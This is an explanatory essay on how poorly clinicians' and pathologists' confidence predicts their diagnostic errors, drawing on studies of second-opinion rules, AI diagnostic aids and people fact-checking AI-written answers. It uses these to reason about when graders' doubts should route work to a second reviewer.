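If a hospital gave a second review to every case in which the faculty wanted help, it would review 60 cases, including 37 of the 50 wrong diagnoses. A random 60 cases would include 30. Wanting help therefore predicted errors better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.64, but a third of the diagnoses that the faculty felt able to make alone were wrong. For the residents, the AUROC was about 0.62, and two-fifths of the diagnoses they felt able to make alone were wrong.

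Experience seems to have made the faculty more accurate without making them much better at knowing when they were wrong. Their accuracy was six points higher than the residents', while they were willing to do without help in 40% of cases, against the residents' 37%. Friedman's group also found that correctness correlated only weakly with people's ratings of confidence in their diagnoses for the students (0.12) and the faculty (0.10), and not significantly for the residents (0.04).

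Unlike Meyer's internists, both residents and faculty were more often underconfident than overconfident. This may be partly because the question was about seeking help. A physician who is 70% sure of a diagnosis may sensibly want help, and if she is right, this method counts her as underconfident. But Friedman warned that unnecessary requests for help can also do harm, because the advice may lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

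Friedman asked whether medical software should wait for physicians to request advice or offer it unprompted. He concluded that it should not always wait, because physicians often don't know when they need advice.

### How general the result is

In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in which clinicians or medical students rated their confidence in a diagnosis. Only 33 of the studies analysed calibration, or how closely confidence matched accuracy. Another 24 measured both but did not analyse calibration, and 20 had no measure of accuracy, mostly because no one knew for certain what was wrong with the patients.

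Across the 33 studies, the reviewers found little evidence that confidence matched accuracy. Some groups were overconfident and others, including trainees, were underconfident. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, and most of the 77 studies had fewer than 100 participants.

Most studies measured confidence on a numerical scale, usually from 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, but they calculated calibration in different ways. Thirteen subtracted accuracy from confidence, 11 compared confidence in right and wrong diagnoses, and 13 used a correlation or regression, with some using more than one method. Only the first method measures overconfidence. The second measures discrimination, so a group could do well in one study and badly in another even if its members judged themselves the same way in both.

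The studies also differed in how they scored diagnoses. In 24 of them, clinicians could list several possibilities, and a physician who lists five diseases is more likely to include the right one than a physician who must name just one. When a physician gives a list, her confidence may refer to the first disease on it or to the whole list.

Aiyer and colleagues argue that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the amount of information. In one study, clinicians became more confident when they received extra patient details that had no diagnostic value.

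Feedback during training improved calibration, as it did for people answering general-knowledge questions. Asking clinicians to consider alternative diagnoses improved both accuracy and calibration. Asking them to reflect without further guidance did not, and neither did educational courses. A multidisciplinary panel was more confident and better calibrated than a single clinician, although only one study looked at groups.

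The evidence on whether experience improves calibration is mixed. Some studies found no improvement, but experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence in them. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, medical students were the most overconfident group, because they were much less accurate than residents and qualified dermatologists but only a little less confident. Friedman's students, by contrast, had realised that the cases were too hard for them, perhaps because it is easier to notice gaps in your knowledge when reading a long case history full of unfamiliar findings than when looking at a photograph of a rash.

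The type of training may also matter. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compared clinicians' confidence in their assessments and plans with independent ratings of how complete these were. Primary care physicians were overconfident, and their confidence did not predict the ratings. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were less confident, and their confidence matched the ratings better.

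The findings also conflict on how physicians' confidence relates to their use of tests and referrals. In one study, hospital doctors with lower confidence ordered more tests, much as the physicians in Meyer's study did. But another study linked higher confidence to more referrals to specialists. A physician who is sure that a patient has a heart problem may refer him to a cardiologist for treatment, so a referral isn't always a request to check the diagnosis.

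### Whether the cases are too hard

More than half of the 77 studies used written cases, which researchers often choose to be difficult because they can learn little about errors from a case that every physician gets right. But difficult cases are often misleading, as they were for the nurses in the emergency simulation. A physician who trusts the usual signs may do very well with ordinary patients, so her confidence might be about right for her own practice even if it is much too high for the cases in the experiment.

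Physicians do look better in some studies with ordinary patients. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* followed residents through 55 real cases. Their final diagnosis agreed with the senior physician's in 51 of them, or 93%. When the final diagnosis was one they had suspected from the start, they rated it "practically certain" about two-thirds of the time, so high confidence went with high agreement. But the senior physician could also be wrong, since two doctors who see the same misleading signs can agree on the wrong disease.

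Written cases also prevent physicians from doing what they normally would when in doubt, such as examining the patient again or waiting a day to see what changes. But greater realism does not always improve accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues describe a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper, so paper cases can inflate both accuracy and confidence.

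If we read the ratings as probabilities, the physicians in Meyer's study were overconfident on the easier cases too, so difficulty can't explain all of their overconfidence. Friedman's results also show that difficult cases don't always produce overconfidence. So the objection is a good reason not to apply Meyer's 58-point gap to the average patient, but it doesn't show that physicians are well calibrated.

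For routing, it matters more whether physicians are less confident when their diagnosis is wrong, and this varies a good deal between studies. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 113 internal medicine residents were about 12 points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists gave themselves a 61% chance of being right when the correct diagnosis was among their top three, and 55% when it wasn't. It was among their top three in only 42% of cases.

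Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, which tested anaesthesiology residents on facts and rules rather than diagnoses. They got 81% of the items right but were confident in only 64% of their answers. Rechecking the other 36% would have found 69% of the wrong answers. But half of the residents were confident in at least one wrong answer.

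This fits the pattern that discrimination improves as material gets easier. A hospital that tests its physicians' confidence on routine cases may therefore overestimate how useful that confidence would be for finding errors in difficult ones.

### Confidence with AI help

Nine of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians computerised decision support, and the results were inconsistent. Confidence rose along with accuracy in one study, did not rise in another, and was lower in two others when clinicians used the computer's recommendations. All of these studies predate the current generation of AI systems.

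*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of RaDaR, an open-source language model that reads a patient's record and suggests rare diseases. The 76 physicians who completed the trial each diagnosed five real cases from a Beijing hospital, first using only their own knowledge. They then reassessed the cases, 40 of them with an internet search and 36 with an internet search and RaDaR. Both groups got about one case in eight right at first. After reassessment, accuracy was 28% in the group with search alone and 49% in the group that also had RaDaR.

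Calibration was worse with RaDaR. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.48 in the RaDaR group and 0.39 in the group without it. Physicians had high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses with RaDaR, compared with 27.1% without it. The two groups were about equally confident in their correct diagnoses. The table combines these figures to show what the results would be for 100 cases, with rounding.

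| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 49 |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 20 | 33 |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 52 | 17 |

RaDaR reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 72 to 51 but increased the number of confident wrong ones from 20 to 33. Suppose a hospital sends every diagnosis made with lower confidence to a specialist who always finds the right answer. The physicians without RaDaR would then have 20 wrong diagnoses, and those with it would have 33. If the specialist corrected only half of the wrong diagnoses she saw, the RaDaR group would have slightly fewer, 42 against 46. The two groups would tie if she corrected about 60%. RaDaR would also save her a lot of work, because far fewer wrong diagnoses would reach her.

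Chen and colleagues describe the analysis of confidence as exploratory. It groups cases by whether the physician was right, not by whether RaDaR was. A physician could be wrong because RaDaR did not list the correct disease, or because she picked the wrong one from its list. On records from the same hospital, RaDaR's top five suggestions included the correct disease about two-thirds of the time, so both kinds of error probably occurred.

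A randomised trial with medical students had a more encouraging result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 91% of students who used a language model had the correct diagnosis among their top five, compared with 47% of those who didn't. Mean confidence was only modestly higher with the model, at 7.0 against 6.1. Confidence that comes from an AI system does little harm when the system is nearly always right, but these averages don't show how confident the students were when they were wrong.

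### When the AI is wrong

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to classify 21 photographs of eardrums as normal or as one of two kinds of middle-ear disease. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made up these probabilities to favour the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three, which let them separate right advice from wrong.

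| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | 67% | 83% |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | 41% | 25% |
| Confidence (1 to 6), AI right | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Confidence (1 to 6), AI wrong | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Wrong advice made people less accurate but did not change their confidence, so they became more overconfident on those three photographs. Yet their confidence became a slightly better sign of which photographs to recheck, since it rose only when the advice was right. The three photographs were harder than the others, and people were less sure of them even before they saw the advice. Wrong advice about a photograph that looked easy might have had a different effect.

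When people had the right answer and the AI system contradicted it, they switched to a wrong answer 54% of the time. This is the harm Friedman feared from unneeded advice. The AI system did not cause all of the switching, because people also abandoned right answers 9% of the time when it agreed with them.

Other studies found that confidence did not distinguish good advice from bad. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, had 21 clinicians judge real records of children who might have autism, half of them with an AI system that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Confidence was somewhat higher with the system (*p* = 0.058), but accuracy was, if anything, lower (57% with it and 67% without, not a significant difference). Clinicians were highly confident whether the system was right or wrong.

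In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists all became more confident in both their wrong and right assessments with AI help.

These results conflict, possibly because clinicians can't see whether the AI system is right and so respond to whether it agrees with them. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that clinicians reading retinal images became more confident when the AI system agreed with them and less confident when it didn't. A wrong suggestion would then lower the confidence of a clinician who had the right answer and keeps it, but raise the confidence of one who had already made the same mistake. The average change in confidence would differ between studies with different proportions of these cases.

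The clinician's knowledge probably matters too. A doctor can look at an eardrum again and doubt the AI system's assessment. A physician who has never seen a patient with the rare disease that RaDaR suggests has much less basis for judging that suggestion.

### Junior and senior doctors with AI

AI help tends to raise junior doctors' confidence the most. In *OncoVision* (2025), junior radiologists reading mammograms went from a mean confidence of 0.75–0.79 to 0.88–0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seniors went from 0.88 to 0.92–0.93, and experts barely changed from about 0.95. With the AI system, the juniors were at least as confident as the seniors had been without it. That confidence would be justified if the juniors also became as accurate, but these averages don't separate right readings from wrong ones.

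Seeing an AI system's output can make physicians more confident without changing their classifications. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output, usually upwards, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No group read the images twice without AI, so some of the increase may come from taking a second look.

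In the studies that separated right assessments from wrong ones, more experienced clinicians did somewhat better. The dental radiologists were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong with AI help, while this gap shrank among students and general dentists. In the autism study, when the AI system was wrong, the trainees were never right and the fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. But judging from the percentages, this comparison rests on ten decisions, with the trainees right in none of four and the trained clinicians right in four of six.

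Larger studies of accuracy show that wrong advice makes experienced doctors less accurate too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In the eardrum study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 20 points among doctors with at least 11 years of experience and by 18 points among students. The experienced doctors remained more accurate only because they had started higher. Confidence on those photographs changed by no more than 0.1 in any group, so neither the students nor the experienced doctors became noticeably less sure as their accuracy fell.

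### Disagreement as a signal

A hospital could instead ask the doctor for a diagnosis before showing her the AI system's, and send the case for a second review if the two differ. Hedman and colleagues' counts give an idea of how well this might work. Without AI, 1,985 of the participants' 5,439 diagnoses were wrong. The AI system was right in 1,530 of those cases, and it contradicted 322 correct diagnoses. Reviewing these 1,852 cases, or 34% of the total, would find 77% of the wrong diagnoses. By comparison, Friedman's faculty wanted help in 60% of their cases, which contained 74% of their wrong diagnoses.

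The comparison is only rough, because the tasks were very different and the researchers had set the AI system to be right 86% of the time. The system was also wrong in the remaining 455 wrong diagnoses. The disagreement rule would still catch some of these, because the doctor and the system had chosen different wrong answers. If they had chosen the same one, the rule would miss the case, and the doctor would probably feel surer of her mistake after seeing the system's answer.

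## Pathologists choosing which biopsies need a second opinion

A hospital that uses disagreement as a signal of possible error needs two diagnoses for every case. But pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, usually get a second opinion on only some of their cases, either because they have doubts or because their laboratory requires one. About two-thirds of American laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for every new diagnosis of invasive cancer. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) compared rules like these to see which would prevent the most errors.

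### Twelve rules for a second opinion

The researchers used 240 breast biopsies that a panel of three experienced breast pathologists had sorted into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but can raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Another 115 practising pathologists each read 60 of the biopsies, for a total of 6,900 readings. A reading counted as an error if its category differed from the panel's. The pathologists also said whether each case was borderline, how difficult it was, and whether they would normally get a second opinion on it, either because they wanted one or because laboratory policy required it.

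The researchers simulated second opinions using diagnoses that pathologists had already made. Between 27 and 30 pathologists had read each biopsy, so the researchers could treat any three of them as the first, second and third readers. They went through every possible combination, more than five million in all. If a rule called for a second opinion and the second reader agreed with the first, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the researchers added the third reader's diagnosis and took the majority, or the middle category if all three differed.

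One of the 12 rules sent every biopsy to a second reader. Three went by the first reader's diagnosis, five by the first reader's doubts or laboratory policy, and three by how many breast biopsies the readers saw each week. These are the results for some of them:

| Biopsies that get a second opinion | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| All | 18.1% |
| Those where the first reader wanted one or policy required it | 19.2% |
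| Those the first reader diagnosed as invasive cancer | 23.9% |

Getting second opinions according to the pathologists' wishes and laboratory policy achieved five-sixths of the improvement from reviewing every biopsy. Reviewing only invasive cancers, the most common policy, was the one rule that produced no statistically significant improvement.

Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week misclassified 21.5% of biopsies when they worked alone, compared with 26.4% for those who saw fewer. When all the readers came from the busier group and every biopsy had a second opinion, the error rate fell to 14.3%, the lowest rate under any rule.

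### What the pathologists' doubts were worth

The table shows how well three signs of doubt picked out the errors. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Sign of doubt | Readings with it | Wrong, with it | Wrong, without it | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted a second opinion | 36% | 37% | 18% | 53% |
| Rated the case difficult | 30% | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Gave low confidence | 18% | 40% | 21% | 30% |

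Pathologists' readings were about twice as likely to be wrong when they wanted a second opinion as when they didn't. But about 800 of the 1,700 errors were in readings for which they wanted no second opinion. Wanting a second opinion distinguished wrong readings from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.62, close to the 0.64 for Friedman's faculty physicians deciding whether to seek help.

Elmore and colleagues found that a second opinion also helped when the first reader had no doubts, although it helped less. This was true for every sign of doubt they tested. Errors fell by another 1.1 per 100 biopsies in the whole set when second readers also reviewed the biopsies that neither the pathologist nor the policy would have sent to them.

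A diagnosis of "benign" is the closest equivalent here to a pass. The pathologists gave it 2,658 times and were wrong 855 times, which was half of all their errors. They had missed atypia in 719 of those readings, DCIS in 133 and invasive cancer in three. They wanted a second opinion most often when they diagnosed atypia (66% of the time), although those diagnoses were wrong less often than the benign ones (26% against 32%). For benign and DCIS diagnoses combined, they wanted one about 29% of the time. A pathologist who has overlooked odd-looking cells can't be worried by them, and so has less reason to want a second opinion.

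Pathologists seem to differ in how well their confidence separates their correct diagnoses from their wrong ones. In *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?*, Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues (2023) used the same readings to calculate an AUROC for each pathologist's confidence ratings. The scores averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Neither expertise in breast pathology nor years of experience nor caseload predicted a pathologist's score. Much of the range may be noise, since each score came from only 60 readings.

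The pathologists with better discrimination also asked for second opinions more selectively. In the researchers' model, a pathologist with an AUROC of 0.8 had about four times the odds of wanting a second opinion when the diagnosis was wrong as when it was right, compared with 1.6 times for a pathologist with an AUROC of 0.5. We would expect some of this link because the pathologists rated their confidence and asked for a second opinion on the same form, about the same case. The ratings may also understate the pathologists' insight, because they rated their confidence in a specific diagnosis but were scored on broad categories. A pathologist could have been unsure of the exact diagnosis but quite sure of the category.

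### Errors removed per second reading

A laboratory with limited time needs to know how many errors each extra reading removes. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) ran a similar simulation in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, with 187 pathologists and 240 skin biopsies ranging from harmless moles to thick melanomas. The task was much harder, and a single reader misclassified 47.9% of the biopsies. The table combines results from both studies.

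| Biopsies that get a second opinion | Second readings per 100 biopsies | Errors removed per 100 biopsies | Errors removed per 100 second readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: all | 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Breast: wanted or required | at least 36 | 5.5 | at most 15 |
| Breast: invasive cancer only | 10 | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Skin: all | 100 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Skin: wanted | 43 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

The second row gives limits because the pathologists wanted a second opinion on 36% of the breast biopsies, and laboratory policies would have added others. The figures also leave out third readings. Two pathologists disagreed about a breast biopsy 30% of the time, so reviewing all 100 takes about 130 extra readings. The rule therefore removes 5.1 errors per 100 extra readings.

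Second readings of skin biopsies were nearly twice as productive when guided by the pathologists' doubts. Reviewing the other 57 of every 100 biopsies as well removed only 0.7 more errors, or about 1.2 per 100 of these extra readings.

The rule for invasive breast cancer looks better here than in the first table. Pathologists who diagnosed invasive cancer were wrong only 83 times in 720, so the rule could have removed at most 1.2 errors per 100 biopsies. Second opinions removed 0.8, or two-thirds of them, although that estimate is very uncertain. A laboratory may still want this rule despite the small reduction, because a false diagnosis of invasive cancer can lead to drastic treatment.

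### Reviewing only the serious diagnoses

In the skin study, rules that required review only for diagnoses of melanoma did not reduce the overall error rate. Under one of these rules, a biopsy got a second opinion only if the first reader had diagnosed a thicker invasive melanoma. This rule raised the error rate for those melanomas from 27.9% to 33.6%. Two other readers could outvote a first reader who had recognised the melanoma, but nobody rechecked the biopsy if she had missed it.

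An editor who asks for a second review only when a grader reports an error would have the same problem. The second reviewer can clear sound work that the grader wrongly rejected, but she never sees the work that the grader wrongly passed. A majority vote makes this worse, because it can also overrule a grader who was right. If a grader can point to a false step in a proof, the others can check that step instead of voting, but pathologists have less to point to when they disagree about whether a mole looks slightly or severely abnormal.

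Even getting second opinions on every biopsy reduced false alarms more than missed disease. In the skin study, the share of biopsies rated too severe fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share rated too mild stayed at about 42%. In the breast study, overly severe readings fell from 9.9% to 6.0% and overly mild ones from 14.8% to 12.1%. False alarms probably vary more from one pathologist to another, so other readers tend to correct them. If most pathologists miss the same subtle sign, a second and third reader will usually miss it too. The panels may also have had a lower threshold than most pathologists for calling a biopsy serious, in which case some of these misses are differences of opinion.

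### The arithmetic of routing

Suppose a rule sends on a fraction *f* of the items, and those items contain a share *s* of the errors. A random sample of the same size would contain a share *f* of the errors on average, so the gain over random review is

*s* / *f*.

For the breast biopsies on which pathologists wanted a second opinion, the gain is 0.53/0.36, or about 1.5. It also equals the error rate among the flagged items divided by the overall error rate (here, 37% divided by 24.7%).

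Suppose an editor has 1,000 solutions that his graders have passed, 150 of which contain an error they missed. Suppose also that the graders doubt their verdicts as often as the pathologists did, which was about 53% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones.

| | Missed error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader has doubts | 80 | 255 | 335 |
| Grader is confident | 70 | 595 | 665 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

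A second review of the 335 doubtful solutions would cover 80 of the missed errors, about 1.6 times the 50 or so that a random 335 would cover. But 70 of the 665 confident passes, more than one in ten, also contain an error. If the editor can accept an error in only one pass in 100, he can't rely on his graders' confidence to decide which solutions don't need a second review.

If he asked his graders to flag anything they were even slightly unsure about, both *f* and *s* would rise, and the gain would usually fall towards 1, which is what he would get by reviewing everything. He has to weigh the effort of another review against the harm of a missed error, as a software manager does when deciding when to order a reinspection.

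The gain formula also treats all missed errors as equally easy for the second reviewer to find. If she finds 60% of them in both groups, she will find 14 errors per 100 doubtful solutions and six per 100 confident ones. But graders may doubt a solution because it is hard, and she may find it hard too. If she finds only 30% of the errors in the doubtful solutions, she will find seven per 100, only slightly more than in the confident ones.

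Breast atypia shows this problem. Pathologists most wanted help with this diagnosis, but biopsies that really had atypia also had the highest error rate. It was 52% with a single reader and stayed above 34% under every second-opinion rule. In the skin study, though, review helped more with doubtful cases than with others, so the difficulty of doubtful cases does not always cancel the benefit of reviewing them.

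### When nearly every verdict is confident

A rule can have a large gain and still be almost useless. In *What factors influence cellular pathologists’ confidence in case reporting?* (Evans, Kimani and colleagues, 2024), 16 British pathologists diagnosed 2,024 cases of breast, gut, skin and kidney disease, most of them routine. Each case went to four specialists, who diagnosed it twice, once with a microscope and once on a screen, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Of the 16,187 diagnoses with a confidence rating, 765 were wrong in a way that would probably have changed the patient's treatment.

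The pathologists gave only 35 diagnoses a confidence rating of 3 or lower, and about 15 of those had a serious error. Sending only those 35 for a second opinion would have a gain of about 9, far better than anything in the breast study, but it would miss 98% of the 765 serious errors. Reviewing every diagnosis with less than top confidence would still reach only a third of those errors, because the pathologists gave the top rating to the other 514.

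All 35 confidence ratings of 3 or lower came from six of the 16 pathologists. A hospital that reviewed only diagnoses with those ratings would never review the other ten pathologists' work, however many errors they made. It could instead review the least confident tenth of each pathologist's diagnoses. That would allow for differences in how people use the scale, but it would not help with pathologists who rate almost everything 7.

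Asking a confident pathologist to look again may not help. One pathologist missed an invasive breast cancer under the microscope and again on screen after a six-week break, reporting the highest confidence both times. In two other diagnoses, pathologists called a lymph node normal when it contained a low-grade lymphoma. Evans and colleagues point out that pathologists would normally order further tests or consult a specialist about such a case, but might not if they were sure the node was normal.

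### Auditing confident verdicts

The editor knows *f* from his own records, but he can't work out *s* by rechecking only the doubtful solutions. He would find up to 80 missed errors among them but not know whether the 665 confident passes contained another seven or another 300. He also has to recheck some of the confident passes, which he should choose at random.

Suppose he picks 50 of the 665 confident passes, which adds 15% to the work of reviewing the 335 doubtful solutions. On average, about five of the 50 will contain an error. Finding them hardly reduces the total number of errors, but it lets him estimate that about 10% of confident passes, or roughly 67 solutions, are wrong. Adding the 80 errors among the doubtful solutions, he estimates *s* as 80/147, or 54%, close to the true 53%.

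He will rarely be this lucky with a sample of 50. Five errors in 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22% for the true rate. If he checks 200 in total and finds 21 errors, the interval narrows to about 7% to 16%. Even if he finds no errors in 50 solutions, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. To be 95% sure that it is below 1%, he would need to check about 300 without finding an error.

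These calculations assume that the auditor finds every error. If she finds only 60%, she will report about three errors in 50, and the editor will think his graders are better than they are. If she tends to miss the same errors as the graders, he can't tell from the audit. He should give audits to his most thorough reviewer, allow her more time than usual, and avoid telling her that the first grader was confident. Elmore and colleagues report that half of the pathologists in an earlier survey said they typically hid their own diagnosis from a second reviewer.

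The audits also give the editor a record of how often his graders are right at each confidence level, which he could not get from their ratings alone. With enough audits, he could correct for overconfidence, as he could with Cleo, and he might discover that only some graders' doubts are informative. His graders would also get feedback on errors they would otherwise never have heard about. Clayton and colleagues note that pathologists often get little or no such feedback, or get it months or years late.

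### Trusting the more confident reader

If two graders have checked the same item and disagree, an editor could accept the more confident grader's verdict. In *When Two Heads Are Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested this rule with people who never met. In one study, 38 people each judged which of two displays contained an odd item and rated their confidence. Koriat paired people of similar accuracy, adjusted their ratings so that nobody was generally more confident than anyone else, and took the more confident answer from each pair on every trial.

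Those answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. They were more accurate than the better member's answers in 18 of 19 pairs. Using the answer of the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

Koriat then used tasks that included some misleading items, which most people got wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
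|---|---|---|---|
| Longer line, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Longer line, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Larger shape, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Larger shape, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

On the misleading items, the more confident answers were less accurate. Koriat argues that people's confidence reflects how consistently the clues that come to mind favour one answer. People share most of those clues, so they tend to be confident in the answer that most others would also give. Confidence is therefore a good guide when the popular answer is right. When two people disagree, the more confident one is probably right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, because the popular answer is Sydney.

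Errors that survive a careful check are likely to resemble the Australian question. Suppose a false step in a proof looks convincing to most mathematicians. A grader who accepts it will be confident, and one who vaguely suspects an error will be less so. The rule would then discard the editor's only warning. The same would happen in any vote weighted by confidence, including one held after an AI debate.

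Doctors' confidence seems to work similarly. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* examined two sets of diagnoses that experts had made twice, months apart. Experts were less confident about cases on which other experts disagreed, whether or not the majority was right. They were also more likely to reverse a diagnosis they had been unsure of the first time. When an expert had given two conflicting diagnoses, choosing the more confident one improved accuracy on cases that most experts got right and reduced it on cases that most got wrong.

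Following the most confident doctor can still be worthwhile overall if misleading cases are rare. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes how Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested this rule on more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They compared both the most confident doctor's diagnosis and the majority's with the best doctor's in the group. If the doctors' abilities differ too much, Kurvers advises relying on the best one instead. Otherwise, a weak but very confident doctor can overrule a better one.

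The rule also depends on confidence predicting accuracy in the setting where it is used. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, general practitioners who were more confident were also more accurate on written cases, but confidence and accuracy were not associated when actors played the patients. A clinic that tested the rule on written cases would therefore get misleading evidence about how well it would work in consultations.

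A disagreement between two graders is usually more informative to an editor than the difference in their confidence. The editor can send the solution to a third grader, as the simulated laboratories did, or ask the grader who objects to show where the error is.

### Test cases and reference diagnoses

In the breast study, each pathologist saw a single slide per biopsy and could not order further tests. CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* reports that critics thought the original experiment represented real practice poorly for this reason, although one of them accepted that it showed how much pathologists vary on borderline cases. Of the participants who later answered a question about how often they saw cases like these in their own work, 74% said always or often.

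The test set's mix of biopsies is a bigger problem for choosing a rule, because atypia made up 30% of the set but makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. Most biopsies in practice are benign. The next table applies the pathologists' error rates for each category to an invented clinic where 80% of biopsies are benign, 5% have atypia, 5% have DCIS and 10% have invasive cancer.

| First reader's diagnosis | Wrong in the test set | Wrong in the invented clinic |
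|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32% | 3% |
| Atypia | 26% | 77% |
| DCIS | 19% | 41% |
| Invasive cancer | 12% | 9% |

In the test set, the pathologists seemed to worry about the wrong diagnoses, since they wanted help most often with atypia but were wrong more often when they said "benign". In the invented clinic, they would be right to worry most about atypia. The 77% is probably too high, because the benign biopsies in the test were harder than usual and pathologists may diagnose atypia less readily when they know it is rare. But the numbers would have to change a great deal before a benign diagnosis became the riskier one.

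The best rule could change too. When a second reader checked every diagnosis except benign ones, the share of benign biopsies that pathologists rated too severe fell from 12.9% to 6.0%. In the test set, this rule sent 61% of biopsies to a second reader and prevented about two such false alarms per 100 biopsies. In the invented clinic, it would send 28% and prevent between five and six. It still could not catch disease that the first reader had missed. To choose a rule, a laboratory therefore needs error rates from its own cases, which random audits can also provide.

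The error rates also depend on treating the panel's diagnosis as the truth. Elmore and colleagues could not check the diagnoses against patients' later outcomes, because removing the tissue and treating the disease changes its course. The panel members first diagnosed the biopsies separately, and those diagnoses matched the eventual consensus 90% of the time overall but only 80% for atypia. A different panel might therefore have accepted some of the pathologists' confident errors on atypia as correct.

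## People fact-checking answers written by AI

People who fact-check an AI system's answer almost always see it before they have an answer of their own, and it usually comes with an argument for it. Pathologists giving a second opinion, by contrast, often don't know what the first reader decided. Fact-checkers who find nothing wrong approve the answer, and they may be more confident in it than they were before checking.

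### Questioning the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people in the UK four questions each. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI model), typically for about seven minutes, and then gave new probabilities. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

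The probability participants gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. These figures are averages of log odds, which tend to be more extreme than averages of probabilities, so 0.81 doesn't prove that participants trusted the model too much. But their accuracy rose only from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

The paper's figures allow a reconstruction of what happened:

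| | Participant ended up right | Participant did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (576 cases) | about 473 | about 103 |
| Model wrong (192 cases) | 72 | 120 |

Participants caught 38% of the model's wrong answers but also failed to accept about 103 right ones. If no participant ended up undecided, 20% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 25% of all the model's answers.

Even the 72 catches overstate how well participants checked the answers. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is wrong but consistent.

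Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They then moved less towards the model's own answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their Brier scores were slightly worse, probably because they were less sure of answers that were usually right.

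### Twenty minutes of research

The participants in that experiment could consult only the model. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check 48 answers each over several weeks, using online searches but no AI tools. GPT-4 wrote the answers, arguing for the option it chose, and was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The freelancers gave probabilities before seeing its answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of research.

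On average, the freelancers' research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the right answer. But they also became surer of the AI's answer when it was wrong, even in a second wave of the experiment, which offered a $15 bonus for each right answer. Their final accuracy was 74%, no better than accepting every AI answer. Half the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to look up, and they did no better, at 73%.

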